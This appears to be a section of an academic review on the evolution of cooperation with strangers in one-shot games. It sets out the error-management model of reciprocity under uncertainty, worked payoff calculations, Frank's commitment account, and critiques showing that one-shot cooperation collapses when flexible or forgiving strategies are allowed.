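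The timing of the matching affected neither what people could earn nor their chance of meeting again. Merely having a particular partner therefore seems to prompt people to cooperate, which is hard to explain if they are calculating payoffs. The experiment is weaker evidence for error management, because people who guard against losing a future partner should respond to signs that they may have one, and neither experiment varied those signs.

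### When does cooperating pay?

Let q be the chance that the game is repeated and, if it is, let w be the chance that each round is followed by another. A player can either play tit-for-tat, which here counts as cooperating, or defect in every round. Let r be the chance that the partner cooperates if the game is repeated.

Cooperating costs c in the first round, whatever the partner does. Whatever help the partner gives in that round arrives anyway, so it makes no difference to the choice. The player gets something back only if the game is repeated and the partner is also cooperating, which has probability qr. In that case, the two go on to cooperate for another w/(1 − w) rounds on average, and each of those rounds is worth b − c. Had the player defected, all of them would have been lost. Cooperating therefore pays when

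qr × w(b − c)/(1 − w) > c,

which is the same as

qr > c(1 − w)/(w(b − c)).

Delton and colleagues derive an equivalent condition in their supporting material. With b = 3, c = 1 and a partner who is sure to cooperate in a repeated game (r = 1), each later round is worth 2. If repeated games last five rounds on average, the four later rounds are worth 8 in total, so cooperating is the better choice when q is above 1/8, or 12.5 percent. If they last ten rounds, the nine later rounds are worth 18, and q only has to exceed 1/18, or about 5.6 percent. Someone who is 90 percent sure that the game is one-shot should defect in the first case and cooperate in the second.

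These thresholds are much lower than the one in the simple repeated game, where the chance of a second round had to exceed 1/3 with the same payoffs. Here that chance is q times w, and 10 percent is enough when repeated games last five rounds, or 5 percent when they last ten. The thresholds are lower because a partner who turns up again must be one of the lasting kind, so many more rounds are likely to follow. In the simple model, the odds of a further round never change, so a partnership with poor odds of a second round will probably end soon even if that round takes place.

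This weakens Fehr and Henrich's argument that ancestral people must often have been better off defecting. They used the same probability of meeting again, w, for every round, so a low chance of a second meeting also meant a low chance of each later one. Whether that was true of ancestral strangers depends on who they were. Taking a small risk to cooperate would have been worthwhile with a stranger who reappeared because he had moved in nearby, but not with a trader who passed through twice in a lifetime.

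The partner's likely behaviour matters as much as the chance of repetition. If only half of partners cooperate in repeated games, the thresholds double to 25 and 11 percent. If none do, cooperating is never the better choice. This would explain why players in one-shot games care what their partner will do, whereas a purely selfish player who was certain of the rules would defect regardless.

### The simulated population

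The formula gives the best reply to a known q, but it doesn't show that selection would produce agents who follow it. Delton and colleagues tested this by simulating a population of 500 agents that evolved for 10,000 generations in each run. In every generation, each agent played either a one-shot or a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a randomly assigned partner.

Agents did not know whether a game was one-shot or repeated. Each saw only a number attached to its partner, which stood for all the cues a person might notice about a stranger or a situation, such as a familiar accent or a place far from home. The program drew the number from one of two bell curves of equal width, with a higher average for repeated games than for one-shot games. The curves overlapped, so a high number made repetition more likely but never certain.

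An agent then either played tit-for-tat or defected in every round. Its earnings plus a baseline of 10 determined its chance of becoming the parent of each member of the next generation. Offspring inherited their parent's way of deciding, with a 5 percent chance of a small random change. Agents did not compete in groups, and no onlookers spread reputations, so a tendency to cooperate could spread only if it benefited the individual through direct reciprocity.

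The runs covered 750 combinations of conditions, with four runs for each. The benefit of an act of help ranged from 1.5 to 10 times its cost, the average length of a repeated game from 2 to 100 rounds, and the share of one-shot games from 10 to 90 percent. The two bell curves were one, two or three standard deviations apart.

The model does not explain how reciprocity began. Delton and Krasnow say they assumed it already existed, as the leading advocates of cultural explanations also do, and asked what else would evolve alongside it. Critics object that the model gives agents only two strategies, and Zimmermann and Efferson (2017) conclude, as their title puts it, that "one-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile."

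### When motives evolve

On the usual view, a rational player forms the most accurate belief possible about the game, then does whatever benefits them most if that belief is true. Delton and colleagues let selection alter one of these steps at a time.

In the first set of simulations, agents' beliefs were as accurate as the cues allowed. Agents knew how common one-shot games were and combined this with the cue using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. An agent believed it was in a one-shot game if that was more likely than a repeated one. Selection could change only how agents acted on their beliefs. Agents in the first generation almost never cooperated when they believed a game was one-shot, which is the best policy on the usual view.

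In the main examples, half of all games were one-shot, b was three times c, and the bell curves were two standard deviations apart. An agent that believed a game was one-shot was wrong 16 percent of the time. When the curves were three standard deviations apart, it was wrong 7 percent of the time. The table compares these figures with the thresholds from the formula.

| Average length of repeated games | Chance that a one-shot belief is wrong | Chance needed for cooperation to pay (r = 1) | Evolved cooperation despite a one-shot belief |
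|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rounds | 16% | 12.5% | 87% |
| 10 rounds | 16% | 5.6% | 96% |
| 10 rounds | 7% | 5.6% | 47% |

The chance of being wrong exceeds the threshold in all three rows, so cooperating is the better choice in each, according to the formula. Selection moved the population toward cooperation from a starting point near zero, but less than halfway in the last row. This is likely because an agent there gains only about 0.2 units per encounter by cooperating, which may be too little to overcome random mutation and luck. The advantage in the first row is not much larger, at about 0.27, so some of the gap between 87 and 47 percent could be due to chance.

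An agent that could respond to the strength of its evidence would be less generous than these percentages suggest. An agent that puts the chance of repetition at 49 percent and one that puts it at 1 percent both count as believing that the game is one-shot, and the first set of simulations required them to cooperate equally often. The 16 percent is an average over weak and strong evidence. For a cue exactly at the one-shot average, Bayes' rule gives a 12 percent chance of repetition, just under the five-round threshold. Such an agent should therefore defect at that cue, but the simulated agents usually cooperated.

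### When beliefs evolve

In the second set of simulations, agents always acted on their beliefs, cooperating if they thought the game was repeated and defecting if they thought it was one-shot. Instead of using Bayes' rule, each agent inherited a cutoff and believed that a game was repeated if the cue was above it. The cutoff started where agents mistook one-shot games for repeated ones as often as the reverse, and selection could move it up or down.

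When b was three times c, half the games were one-shot, and the bell curves were two standard deviations apart, the cutoff fell a long way. Agents ended up cooperating in about 60 percent of one-shot games and defecting in only 1 percent of repeated games.

The formula predicts nearly the same result. Delton and colleagues do not give the following calculation, but anyone can do it by hand. Suppose that the cues average −1 in one-shot games and 1 in repeated games, with a standard deviation of 1, and that repeated games last ten rounds. Since the two kinds of game are equally common, the odds that a game with cue x is repeated equal the height of the repeated curve at x divided by the height of the one-shot curve, which simplifies to e^(2x). Cooperating pays when q is above 1/18, which corresponds to odds of 1 to 17. Setting e^(2x) = 1/17 gives

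x = −(ln 17)/2 ≈ −1.42.

This cutoff is 0.42 standard deviations below the one-shot average, so agents should cooperate in the roughly 66 percent of one-shot games whose cues lie above it. It is 2.42 standard deviations below the repeated average, so agents should wrongly defect in about 0.8 percent of repeated games. The calculation assumes r = 1, which is nearly true if partners cooperate in more than 99 percent of repeated games. If repeated games last only five rounds, the cutoff is about −0.97, and agents should cooperate in about 49 percent of one-shot games.

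The next table, also calculated by hand, shows why the best cutoff is so far from the most accurate one. It covers an agent's 1,000 encounters, half of them one-shot. The repeated games last ten rounds on average, and partners always cooperate in them.

| Policy | Wrongly cooperates (cost 1 each) | Wrongly defects (cost 17 each) | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 0, the most accurate | 79 | 79 | about 1,430 |
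| Cutoff at −1.42, the most profitable | 331 | 4 | about 400 |
| Tit-for-tat with everyone | 500 | 0 | 500 |

The most profitable policy makes more than twice as many errors as the most accurate one but loses less than a third as much, so a player who forms the most accurate belief and acts on it does worse than a more generous one. *Evolution of Generosity*, a summary from Delton and colleagues' own research centre, the Center for Evolutionary Psychology, calls this result surprising given widely held theories in economics and biology.

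Playing tit-for-tat with everyone is nearly as good as using the best cutoff, so agents in these conditions gain little by distinguishing strangers from future partners. This may be why the distance between the bell curves accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in evolved cooperation in the first set of simulations and half a percent in the second.

The same reasoning may apply to other kinds of uncertainty. Someone who thinks nobody is watching may be wrong, and a ruined reputation can do far more harm than one wasted favour. Likewise, game theory predicts that cooperation will break down in a repeated game with a known last round, but people are seldom sure which round will be the last. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology expects selection to have favoured some extra generosity in both situations, although the simulations did not include either.

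### How likely was another meeting?

In the second set of simulations, the share of one-shot games explained about a third of the variation in how readily agents cooperated. It mattered much less in the first set, where the agents' beliefs already took it into account. The explanation therefore depends partly on how often ancestral people met someone only once.

Delton and colleagues think that one-shot encounters were very rare among hunter-gatherers who lived in bands. They suspect that even 10 percent, the lowest share they simulated, is about ten times too high. This is hard to reconcile with the droughts, long journeys and raids that Fehr and Henrich describe. But the account does not depend on such a low figure, since half of the games in the main examples were one-shot. Delton and colleagues also repeated both sets of simulations under harsher conditions, in which agents accidentally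 defected in one of every 20 attempts to cooperate, and a single defection ended cooperation for good. Agents still evolved to cooperate in one-shot games, and the errors substantially reduced this cooperation only when 90 percent of games were one-shot.

Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2013), in *Meeting now suggests we will meet again*, estimated the chance that two people who meet will meet again, based only on the fact that people take time to travel. They ran 8,250 simulations in which 125, 250 or 500 agents wandered at random across a square for 500 steps. Two agents met if they came within a set distance, equivalent to between 100 metres and 1.1 kilometres at the population densities of traditional foragers. Agents who met had about a 50 percent chance of meeting again when steps were of medium length, and about a 60 percent chance when the meeting distance was medium. These figures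 were at least 30 and 40 percentage points higher, respectively, than the chance that an agent would later meet any given member of the population. When agents jumped to a random place at each step, having just met did not affect their chance of meeting later.

A 50 percent chance is far above the thresholds of 12.5 and 5.6 percent, although a later meeting matters only if it brings another opportunity to cooperate. Krasnow and colleagues add that real foragers would have met more often than if they had wandered at random, because they visited the same water, food and shelter.

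However, real foragers had homes, unlike the simulated agents. Two families who meet at a distant water hole in a drought may go back in opposite directions when the rain comes. The average chance of meeting again can therefore be high even when the chance is very low for people who are visibly far from home, and these are the meetings that matter most to the dispute. Krasnow and colleagues propose that people start from the average and adjust it in response to cues. If people adjust it well, they should be much less generous to someone from far away than to an unfamiliar neighbour.

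Evidence from the present is also incomplete. Pachur, Schooler and Stevens (2014), in *We'll Meet Again*, had 40 young adults from universities in Berlin record their social contacts for 100 days. Participants had contact with the typical member of their network on only 5.5 percent of days. Treating this figure as the continuation probability, Pachur and colleagues calculated that the benefit of helping would have to be at least 18 times the cost for tit-for-tat to evolve.

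That ratio is too pessimistic here, because it uses the chance of contact on a single day. If contacts were independent from day to day, a person with a 5.5 percent daily chance would be more than 99 percent likely to turn up again within 100 days. Pachur and colleagues conclude that true one-shot encounters are rare. But their diaries counted only conversations of at least five minutes and written messages of at least 100 words, so they provide little evidence about brief encounters, such as helping a stranger with a pram.

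### Where the effect fails

Kindness to strangers is a poor policy when relationships are short. If repeated games last only two rounds on average and b is three times c, cooperating is worthwhile only when repetition is more likely than not, so an agent that believes a game is one-shot should defect. If games are that short and b is only 1.5 times c, cooperating isn't worthwhile even in a game that is certain to be repeated. Delton and Krasnow stress that when defection is best in long relationships, an agent loses nothing by mistaking a long relationship for a one-shot game.

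Krasnow and Delton (2016), in *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?*, describe the region where one-shot cooperation did not evolve as very small, and largely the same as the region where reciprocity fails altogether. But its size depends on which values they tested. Four of the five average interaction lengths were at least five rounds, and eight of the ten benefit levels were at least three times the cost of cooperating. If they had tested a larger share of short interactions and small benefits, one-shot cooperation would have failed to evolve in more cases.

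The need for large benefits may help to explain why other primates are not kind to strangers. Krasnow and colleagues report that one-shot cooperation evolves only if the average gain is more than two or three times the cost. They doubt that other animals gained this much over a lifetime, whereas humans can exchange specialised skills and knowledge. This would fill the gap in the mismatch hypothesis that the comparison with chimpanzees exposed, but it remains a plausible conjecture because Krasnow and colleagues did not measure the gains for humans or chimpanzees.

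The model explains some kinds of generosity better than others. It fits the finding that people cooperate more in prisoner's dilemmas with a larger joint gain. But Krasnow and Delton introduce the puzzle with two other cases, the dictator game and tipping a waiter abroad. In both, the recipient gains exactly the amount the giver loses, so b equals c and giving is never the best policy under the formula. The model can explain these cases only if the money is worth more to the recipient than to the giver, or if people apply a habit from exchanges that produce a joint gain.

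Very reliable cues remove the effect even when relationships are long and valuable. If agents are wrong only 7 percent of the time when they believe a game is one-shot, and repeated games last five rounds, the chance of repetition is below the 12.5 percent threshold and they should defect whenever they hold that belief. With b = 3, c = 1 and a 1 percent chance of repetition, repeated games would need to average more than 50 rounds after the first for cooperation to be the better choice, and with no chance of repetition, no length would be enough.

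Laboratory instructions are meant to rule out a repeat meeting. The account can explain why people cooperate anyway only if the instructions affect their choices less than they affect what people say they believe. Delton and colleagues argue that the process governing cooperation may be as hidden from us as the early stages of vision. Krasnow and colleagues compare it to colour perception, which can make a yellow car look blue under the artificial lights of a car park at night.

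This brings the explanation of laboratory behaviour close to the mismatch hypothesis, and *Super-additive cooperation* describes one-shot cooperation on this view as a residue of selection under ancestral conditions. The two accounts differ more outside the laboratory, because a policy of kindness may still benefit those who follow it, on average, whether or not one calls each wasted favour a mistake. Cooperating in the laboratory also requires less self-deception than it might seem. With b = 3, c = 1 and ten expected rounds if the game is repeated, a player who sees a 6 percent chance of repetition, despite what the experimenter says, does better to cooperate, provided the partner would cooperate too.

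## Can one act be a mistake and still come from the best policy?

Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a 30 percent chance of rain will usually carry it for nothing. Few people would call the decision a mistake, although on most days it turns out to be wasted effort. Much of the disagreement about one-shot cooperation comes from using one word for both things. "Mistake" can mean at least four things here:

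- a false belief about the situation, such as thinking that the partner will be back
- an act that leaves the actor worse off on this occasion
- a disposition that lowered people's reproductive success (their fitness) where it evolved
- a disposition that lowers their fitness now

The main accounts give different answers about each.

| | Mismatch hypothesis | Uncertainty account | Cultural account |
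|---|---|---|---|
| Does the cooperator believe something false? | Possibly | Not necessarily | No |
| Does the act cost the cooperator? | Yes | Yes, if the partner never returns | Yes, if nobody finds out |
| Did the disposition lower fitness where it evolved? | No | No | No, once groups punished rule-breakers |
| Does it lower fitness now? | Yes | Only if return has become too rare | Only if communities no longer reward people who keep the rules |

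All three accounts agree that the disposition was useful where it evolved. They disagree about why it was useful and whether it still is.

The question of false beliefs matters less than it seems, because cooperation evolved in the simulations both when selection acted on motives and when it acted on beliefs. Suppose an agent cooperates when the chance of another meeting is 6 percent. One can say that it wrongly expects to meet the partner again, or that it rightly expects not to but takes a gamble in which it has little to lose. Its behaviour is the same under either description. Delton and colleagues suspect that selection has altered both beliefs and motives.

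### One disposition in three situations

Someone might help strangers unless there are very strong signs that they won't meet again. As before, helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, repeated relationships last ten rounds on average, and partners in them return help.

A traveller meets a stranger from a distant camp, and given the cues, there is a 10 percent chance that they will deal with each other again. Helping lowers the traveller's payoff by 1, but one time in ten it leads to later rounds worth 18 in total, so the average gain is 0.1 × 18 − 1 = 0.8. Nine out of ten such favours therefore leave the traveller worse off, but the policy of helping is still a good one. If relationships last only five rounds, the average is 0.1 × 8 − 1 = −0.2, and the policy itself is a mistake.

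The later rounds also have to involve favours of similar size. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) point out in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* that even people who meet constantly may rarely have a major opportunity to help each other. Two people might share food ten times in a fortnight, but it could take longer than a lifetime for them to have ten chances to save each other's lives.

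If the traveller knows there will be no other meeting, helping loses 1 every time, however long and valuable repeated relationships are, so the uncertainty account can't justify cooperating. Delton and colleagues reply that nobody is ever in this position, because any two living people might meet again, and an encounter becomes one-shot only in retrospect.

This is a good reply about travellers, but a weaker one about anonymous experiments. In Delton and colleagues' model, a repeat meeting matters only if the partners recognise each other, and the researchers acknowledge that anonymity prevents this. Two students who played each other through a computer may sit side by side in a lecture the next day without knowing they were partners. The relevant probability is therefore that of a *recognised* repeat meeting, which a careful experimenter can bring close to zero.

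Krasnow and Delton explain cooperation in that case by analogy with contraception. Men are attracted to women who use it, even though these women cannot currently conceive, because attraction evolved to respond to cues such as age and health before such technology existed. They describe anonymous one-shot encounters as anomalous in the same way. But this explanation is the mismatch hypothesis applied to the laboratory, and it does not require one kind of error to be worse than the other.

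Suppose people evolved where half of all encounters with strangers led to repeated dealings, and they adopted the most profitable cutoff from the previous section. Over 1,000 encounters, they would earn about 8,100 points more than people who always defected. Their descendants then move to a city where only 10 encounters in 1,000 lead to further dealings. With the same cutoff, they help about 655 people who never return and gain about 169 points from those who do, for a net loss of roughly 490 points. They would do better in the city by helping only strangers who look almost like typical long-term partners, which would gain them about 60 points.

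This fits the mismatch hypothesis, in which a useful disposition has become harmful, but the same disposition also evolves under the uncertainty account. The two accounts are compatible, since uncertainty can explain why selection favoured the disposition and mismatch can explain why it is now a disadvantage. How rare repeated encounters have become is still disputed. With these payoffs, the old cutoff stays advantageous as long as at least 38 encounters in 1,000 are repeated, so modern life would have to be very anonymous to make it a bad policy.

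### How much cooperation comes from coarse beliefs?

In the simulations where motives evolved, agents could only sort encounters into "one-shot" and "repeated", which made them more generous than their evidence warranted. An agent that had the same cues but acted on the exact odds would help less often. With repeated games of five rounds, it would help in 46 percent of the encounters it considered probably one-shot, while the simulated agents evolved to help in 87 percent. With ten rounds, the figures are 65 and 96 percent, and with ten rounds and more reliable cues, they are 28 and 47 percent. The coarse sorting therefore seems to account for between a third and a half of this cooperation.

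Accounting for this objection makes the effect smaller but does not remove it, since the finer agent still helps many people who will probably never return. The objection also does not apply to the simulations in which beliefs evolved, where the cutoff settled close to the most profitable one.

A coarse rule can even be the best one once the burden of finer judgement is counted. In the previous section's ten-round example, helping everyone earns only about 0.1 points less per encounter than the best use of the cues. Helping everyone is therefore better if the time and attention used in judging a stranger, or the goodwill lost by visibly hesitating, are worth more than a tenth of a favour. In the city, the best coarse rule is to help no stranger at all, which earns only about 0.06 points less per encounter than careful judgement. The burden of judging strangers can therefore explain why people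 might use a simple rule, but a generous rule is best only where return is common enough.

Akdeniz and van Veelen doubt that people need such a rule, because participants in repeated games distinguish rather accurately between high and low probabilities of another round. People who can do this should be able to do it with strangers with little extra effort. But participants in those games did not have to work out the odds from a stranger's accent or clothes, so the results show only that people can use the odds once they have them.

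### Frank's commitment account

The economist Robert Frank proposed a different explanation of how a beneficial disposition can lead to an act that leaves a person worse off, and it applies even when people have no chance of meeting again. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, observes that a blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but that people known to be blushers have a great advantage in situations that require trust. *Passions Within Reason* (1988) extended the idea to emotions in general. As Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, guilt can stop people from cheating even when they would gain by it, and anger can make them punish a cheat even when they lose more than they gain by doing so.

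In Akdeniz and van Veelen's version of the trust game, a trustor has 3 euros and can keep them or send them to a trustee. The money doubles on the way, and the trustee decides how much of the 6 euros to return. A trustor who expects a selfish trustee to return nothing keeps the 3 euros, and the trustee gets nothing. But if the trustor knows that the trustee would feel too guilty to keep it all and would return 4 euros, the trustor sends the money and ends with 4, while the trustee ends with 2. Returning the money costs the trustee 4 euros at the moment of choice, but the trustee still ends up 2 euros better off than a selfish one, because the trustor would not have sent a selfish trustee anything.

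Commitment can help by changing what an existing partner does, as here, or by attracting partners who are free to choose. In the ultimatum game, these effects conflict. Someone who is sure to reject low offers will get better offers from a partner who can't leave, but partners with a choice will prefer someone more accommodating.

All this depends on how well trustors can detect commitment. Suppose that trustors judge trustees correctly 80 percent of the time and trust only those who look committed. A committed trustee then earns 2 euros in 80 percent of encounters, or 1.6 on average, and a selfish one earns 6 euros in 20 percent, or 1.2 on average. If trustors are right less than 75 percent of the time, selfish trustees do better.

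Even at 80 percent accuracy, committed trustees can't completely replace selfish ones. Once more than about 92 percent of trustees are committed, even those who look selfish are worth trusting, so trustors trust everyone and selfish trustees earn 6 euros every time. Commitment also has trouble getting started, because if fewer than about 43 percent of trustees are committed, trusting even those who look committed is too risky. Akdeniz and van Veelen likewise expect a permanent contest between people who are committed, people who fake it and people who try to tell them apart. This would explain why selfish and cooperative people coexist, which the mismatch hypothesis does not, although the payoffs in this example would leave far fewer selfish people than experimenters find.

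*We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) pooled six studies of how well people predict cooperation. Students talked for 10 to 30 minutes, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma, and predicted each other's choices. The odds that a player predicted cooperation were about 2.2 times as high when the partner went on to cooperate as when the partner defected. If players recognise cooperators and defectors equally well, their accuracy was about 60 percent, which is too low for commitment to pay in the trust game above. It could be enough if trust created more value. If the 3 euros grew to 30, committed trustees who still returned 4 would do better than selfish ones at any accuracy above 54 percent, provided that enough trustees were committed for trustors to take the risk.

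People are worse at predicting each other's choices when the game comes as a surprise. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013), 105 students chatted in groups of three for ten minutes before an unannounced prisoner's dilemma. They cooperated in 66 percent of their choices but predicted each other's choices no better than chance. Sparks and colleagues suggest that strangers who don't expect such a game may be judging each other on other qualities.

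Game theorists have long doubted that people can reliably read each other's dispositions, a belief Binmore (2006) calls the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy". Frank answers that moral emotions produce signs that are hard to fake. But Manson and colleagues point out that any mutation that let defectors produce these signs as easily as cooperators would spread. Akdeniz and van Veelen propose setting this problem aside, arguing that people's behaviour shows they did evolve a way to commit. That conclusion is premature, because the other accounts explain much of the same behaviour without any commitment.

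In an anonymous game the partner can't see the player, so commitment brings no benefit, and Akdeniz and van Veelen accept that only its disadvantages show up in such experiments. Frank's account can justify cooperating with someone the player will certainly never meet again, as long as that person can first judge what the player is like. On this account, cooperation through a computer has to be a side effect of a disposition that benefits the player in face-to-face dealings.

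### Is the kindness sincere?

None of these ultimate explanations implies that people who help strangers are secretly pursuing their own advantage. Delton and colleagues suggest that selection may have produced motives that make people generous even when they see nothing to gain.

On Frank's account, the disposition is profitable partly because it is sincere. Akdeniz and van Veelen illustrate this with two friends who each end up with 3 if lucky and 0 if not. If only one is lucky, sharing leaves both with 2. If each is lucky half the time, independently of the other, friends who share average 1.75 and friends who don't average 1.5. The lucky friend always does better by keeping everything, so people should look for friends who will share because they care. Someone who helps only as an investment has no reason to help a friend who will never be able to return the help, but someone who cares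 will help anyway, perhaps thinking "you would have done the same for me".

### Observations that would separate the accounts

Cooperation in a single anonymous game is weak evidence for one account over another, because all of them can explain it. The following observations would be more informative.

- **The odds of return change, but the surroundings don't.** Under the uncertainty account, cooperation should fall as the odds fall, and fall sooner when relationships are short or the gains are small. If the behaviour is a misfire of rules that respond to ancestral cues, a printed probability should matter much less than a familiar accent.
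- **Players learn what others consider right.** This should change behaviour most under the cultural account. The dictator game is the best place to test it, because in a prisoner's dilemma such information may also change what players expect their partner to do, and this matters under the uncertainty account too.
- **Partners can look each other over but will never meet again.** If Frank is right, cooperative people should receive better treatment in such encounters, or more offers of partnership. The other accounts give no reason to expect this when partners know nothing of each other's past.
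- **People move from a village to a large city.** If they adjust to the odds of return, they should become less generous to strangers. If they follow norms, they should become more like their new neighbours, whatever the odds. A fixed misfire would leave their behaviour unchanged.
- **Researchers follow generous people for years.** People who help strangers should end up worse off than otherwise similar people if the disposition is now costly, and no worse off if it is still good policy. Money would be only a rough measure, since the evolutionary claims concern numbers of descendants.
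- **People make errors in repeated games.** If selection mainly guarded against wrongly defecting, people should seldom defect when a game is likely to continue. Yet *Facing the Grim Truth*, a study of repeated games against computer opponents, notes that a significant proportion of people always defect even when the chance of further rounds is high enough to support cooperation. This counts against the uncertainty account unless those people expected their partners to defect, in which case defecting was no error.

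## Does the uncertainty account survive more flexible strategies?

The agents that Delton and colleagues simulated either played tit-for-tat or defected in every round. An agent that mistook a lasting relationship for a one-shot game therefore kept defecting, and its partner never forgave it. McNally and Tanner (2011), in *Flexible strategies, forgiveness, and the evolution of generosity in one-shot encounters*, objected that real relationships can recover more easily from a bad start. As Raihani and Bshary explain the objection, a wary agent could begin to cooperate once it saw that the interaction was continuing, or its partner could forgive the initial defection. Cooperation would then begin a little late, and the first move would matter much less.

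### The price of a cold start

In the earlier ten-round example, with b = 3 and c = 1, a player who defects throughout against a tit-for-tat partner ends up 17 points worse off than one who cooperates throughout. A player who defects in the first round and cooperates from the second loses much less. This player gains 1 point in the first round by not helping. In the second round, which takes place 90 percent of the time, the partner retaliates and the player misses out on 3 points. From the third round on, both cooperate. The average loss is therefore only 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7 points, a tenth of the loss from defecting throughout.

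Helping a stranger is therefore worthwhile only if another meeting is much more likely. Helping costs c now and, with probability qw, avoids losing b in a second round, so it is worthwhile only when q is above c/(wb). In this example, the threshold rises from 5.6 percent to 37 percent. In the earlier example with cues, agents using the most profitable cutoff cooperated in about 66 percent of one-shot games. That falls to about 23 percent if the alternative to tit-for-tat is a strategy that defects first and then cooperates. This is still slightly more cooperation than the 16 percent produced by the most accurate cutoff.

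If the partner overlooks a single defection, even that disappears, because the wary player gains 1 in the first round and loses nothing afterwards. Defecting first is then better even in a game that is certain to be repeated.

Delton and colleagues responded in the same issue, in *Reply to McNally and Tanner* (2011). They agreed that the advantage of initial cooperation might be smaller if defectors could change their behaviour, but maintained that selection would still favour it. They also argued that a hesitant strategy is the wrong model of human behaviour, because it is never generous on the first move with a new partner, while people often are.

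The calculation above supports their claim about direction, as long as partners retaliate. The second argument is weaker. It excludes hesitant strategies because people do not behave that way, which assumes the first-move generosity that a model is supposed to explain. A model has to let hesitant strategies compete and show that they lose.

### Letting the hesitant compete

Zefferman (2013) ran that competition in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*. He rebuilt the original model with help from its creators and simulated all 750 combinations of conditions with three sets of strategies. He also repeated every combination with ten partners per lifetime, because an agent with only one partner can outscore everyone else in its generation by happening to have one very long game.

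With the original pair of strategies, Zefferman found high rates of one-shot cooperation, as Delton and colleagues had. When he replaced permanent defection with Dimas, a strategy that defects once and then cooperates, one-shot cooperation became less common.

The third set contained a shrewder penitent strategy and a more forgiving partner strategy. The penitent defects in the first round, cooperates in the second, and keeps cooperating until its partner defects, then always defects. The forgiving strategy, tit-for-two-tats, retaliates only after two defections in a row, and 5 percent of the agents started with it instead of tit-for-tat. One-shot cooperation collapsed in every combination. Agents even evolved to defect in the first round when the cues strongly suggested the game would be repeated.

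The collapse has two stages. First, when some agents defect in the first round, tit-for-tat players retaliate and ruin relationships that could have been good, so forgiving players do better than tit-for-tat players. Then, once forgiving players are common, defecting in the first round carries no penalty, and everyone learns to do it. These populations still cooperate from the second round onward, but an experimenter who tested them with a one-shot game would see only selfish behavior because there is no second round.

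Zefferman also calculated what happens when agents receive no cues. A population that opens by cooperating can then resist rare defectors under roughly 85 percent of the 250 remaining combinations of conditions. It can resist rare penitents of the Dimas type under 64 percent, and the third set of strategies under none.

Delton and Krasnow replied that this is what their own model predicts. In the third set, defecting first is the best policy even in a relationship that is certain to last, so there is no harmful error for selection to prevent. They describe the mix of strategies as carefully chosen, and say that Zefferman is really asking how reciprocity can evolve at all, whereas they had assumed that it can.

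They are right about the logic, but the reply also shows that the uncertainty account depends on much besides uncertainty. Kindness to strangers evolves if lasting partners would punish an initial defection for more than a round or so. Forgiving partners remove that pressure, and there are good reasons to expect them. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculated how all the very simple strategies fare against each other when players sometimes make errors. Evolution led either to one of two uncooperative outcomes or to a cooperative alliance in which a forgiving strategy was the most common. Errors therefore seem to favour partners with whom a player loses little by defecting at the start.

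### Giving a little less

In all these models, an agent can only help or not help, but someone sharing meat can also hand over a slightly smaller piece. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr (2024) let agents choose any amount, and concluded that repeated dealings then fail to support lasting cooperation even between partners who are sure to meet again. If they are right, the uncertainty account can't rely on repeated dealings to create the valuable relationships that were supposed to make kindness to strangers worth the risk.

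In their game, each player starts with one unit. The first mover sends any part of it to the second mover, and the amount sent doubles. The second mover then sends back any part of her own unit, which also doubles. If both send everything, each ends with 2 units instead of 1. In a repeated game, the pair play again with new units.

An agent inherits an initial transfer and a response function. It sends the initial transfer if it moves first in the first interaction, and the response function determines all its other transfers from the partner's latest one. The simplest response is perfect reciprocity, sending exactly what the partner just sent. The table gives three other examples, with transfers as shares of the unit.

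| Type of response | Reply to nothing | Reply to half | Reply to everything | Where two such players end up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | 20% | 60% | 100% | Both send everything |
| De-escalating | 0% | 40% | 80% | Both send nothing |
| Ambiguous | 20% | 50% | 80% | Both send half |

Escalators, de-escalators and ambiguous reciprocators all give more when they receive more, so all three are reciprocal. An escalator responds to anything short of full cooperation by giving a bit more than it received, while a de-escalator responds to any transfer by giving a bit less. An ambiguous reciprocator gives more than it received from a stingy partner and less than it received from a generous one.

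Ambiguous strategies can arise only if a strategy is described by enough numbers, or dimensions. With two, one number sets the initial transfer and the other sets the whole response, so ambiguous responses are impossible. With three, the replies to receiving nothing and to receiving everything can change separately, and small mutations constantly produce ambiguous strategies. For example, a de-escalator becomes ambiguous if its reply to nothing rises from 0 to 20 percent, and an escalator becomes ambiguous if its reply to everything falls from 100 to 80 percent. A fourth number allows curved responses, such as punishing low transfers with still lower ones while rewarding high transfers with higher ones.

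### How drift undoes cooperation

With two dimensions, cooperative strategies spread and last under a wide range of conditions. They often spread with three or four dimensions too, but they never last.

The problem starts when cooperation is going well. If all escalators in a population begin by sending everything, none ever receives a smaller transfer. An escalator's reply to a small transfer then has no effect on its earnings, so selection hardly acts on that reply, and it drifts up or down by chance.

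An escalator's response to smaller transfers matters a great deal, however, when a mutant starts holding something back. The mutant gains 1 for each unit it keeps and loses 2 for each unit its partner withholds in response, because transfers double. Over a long series of rounds, holding back therefore benefits the mutant if the partner's transfer falls by less than half a unit for each unit withheld. The escalator in the table would send 20 percent in reply to nothing and 100 percent in reply to everything, so its transfer falls by 0.8 for each unit withheld, which is enough to deter the mutant. But an escalator that would send 80 percent in reply to nothing reduces its transfer by only 0.2. The two behave identically as long as everyone cooperates, but a population that has drifted towards the second kind is easy to exploit.

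Efferson and colleagues find that the escalators selection settles on can often resist ambiguous strategies, but almost identical escalators can't, so a tiny amount of drift is enough to let ambiguous strategies spread. De-escalating strategies then replace the ambiguous ones, and the population ends up with low initial transfers and partners who give back less than they get. We should therefore expect few ambiguous reciprocators among living people, even if they once undermined cooperation.

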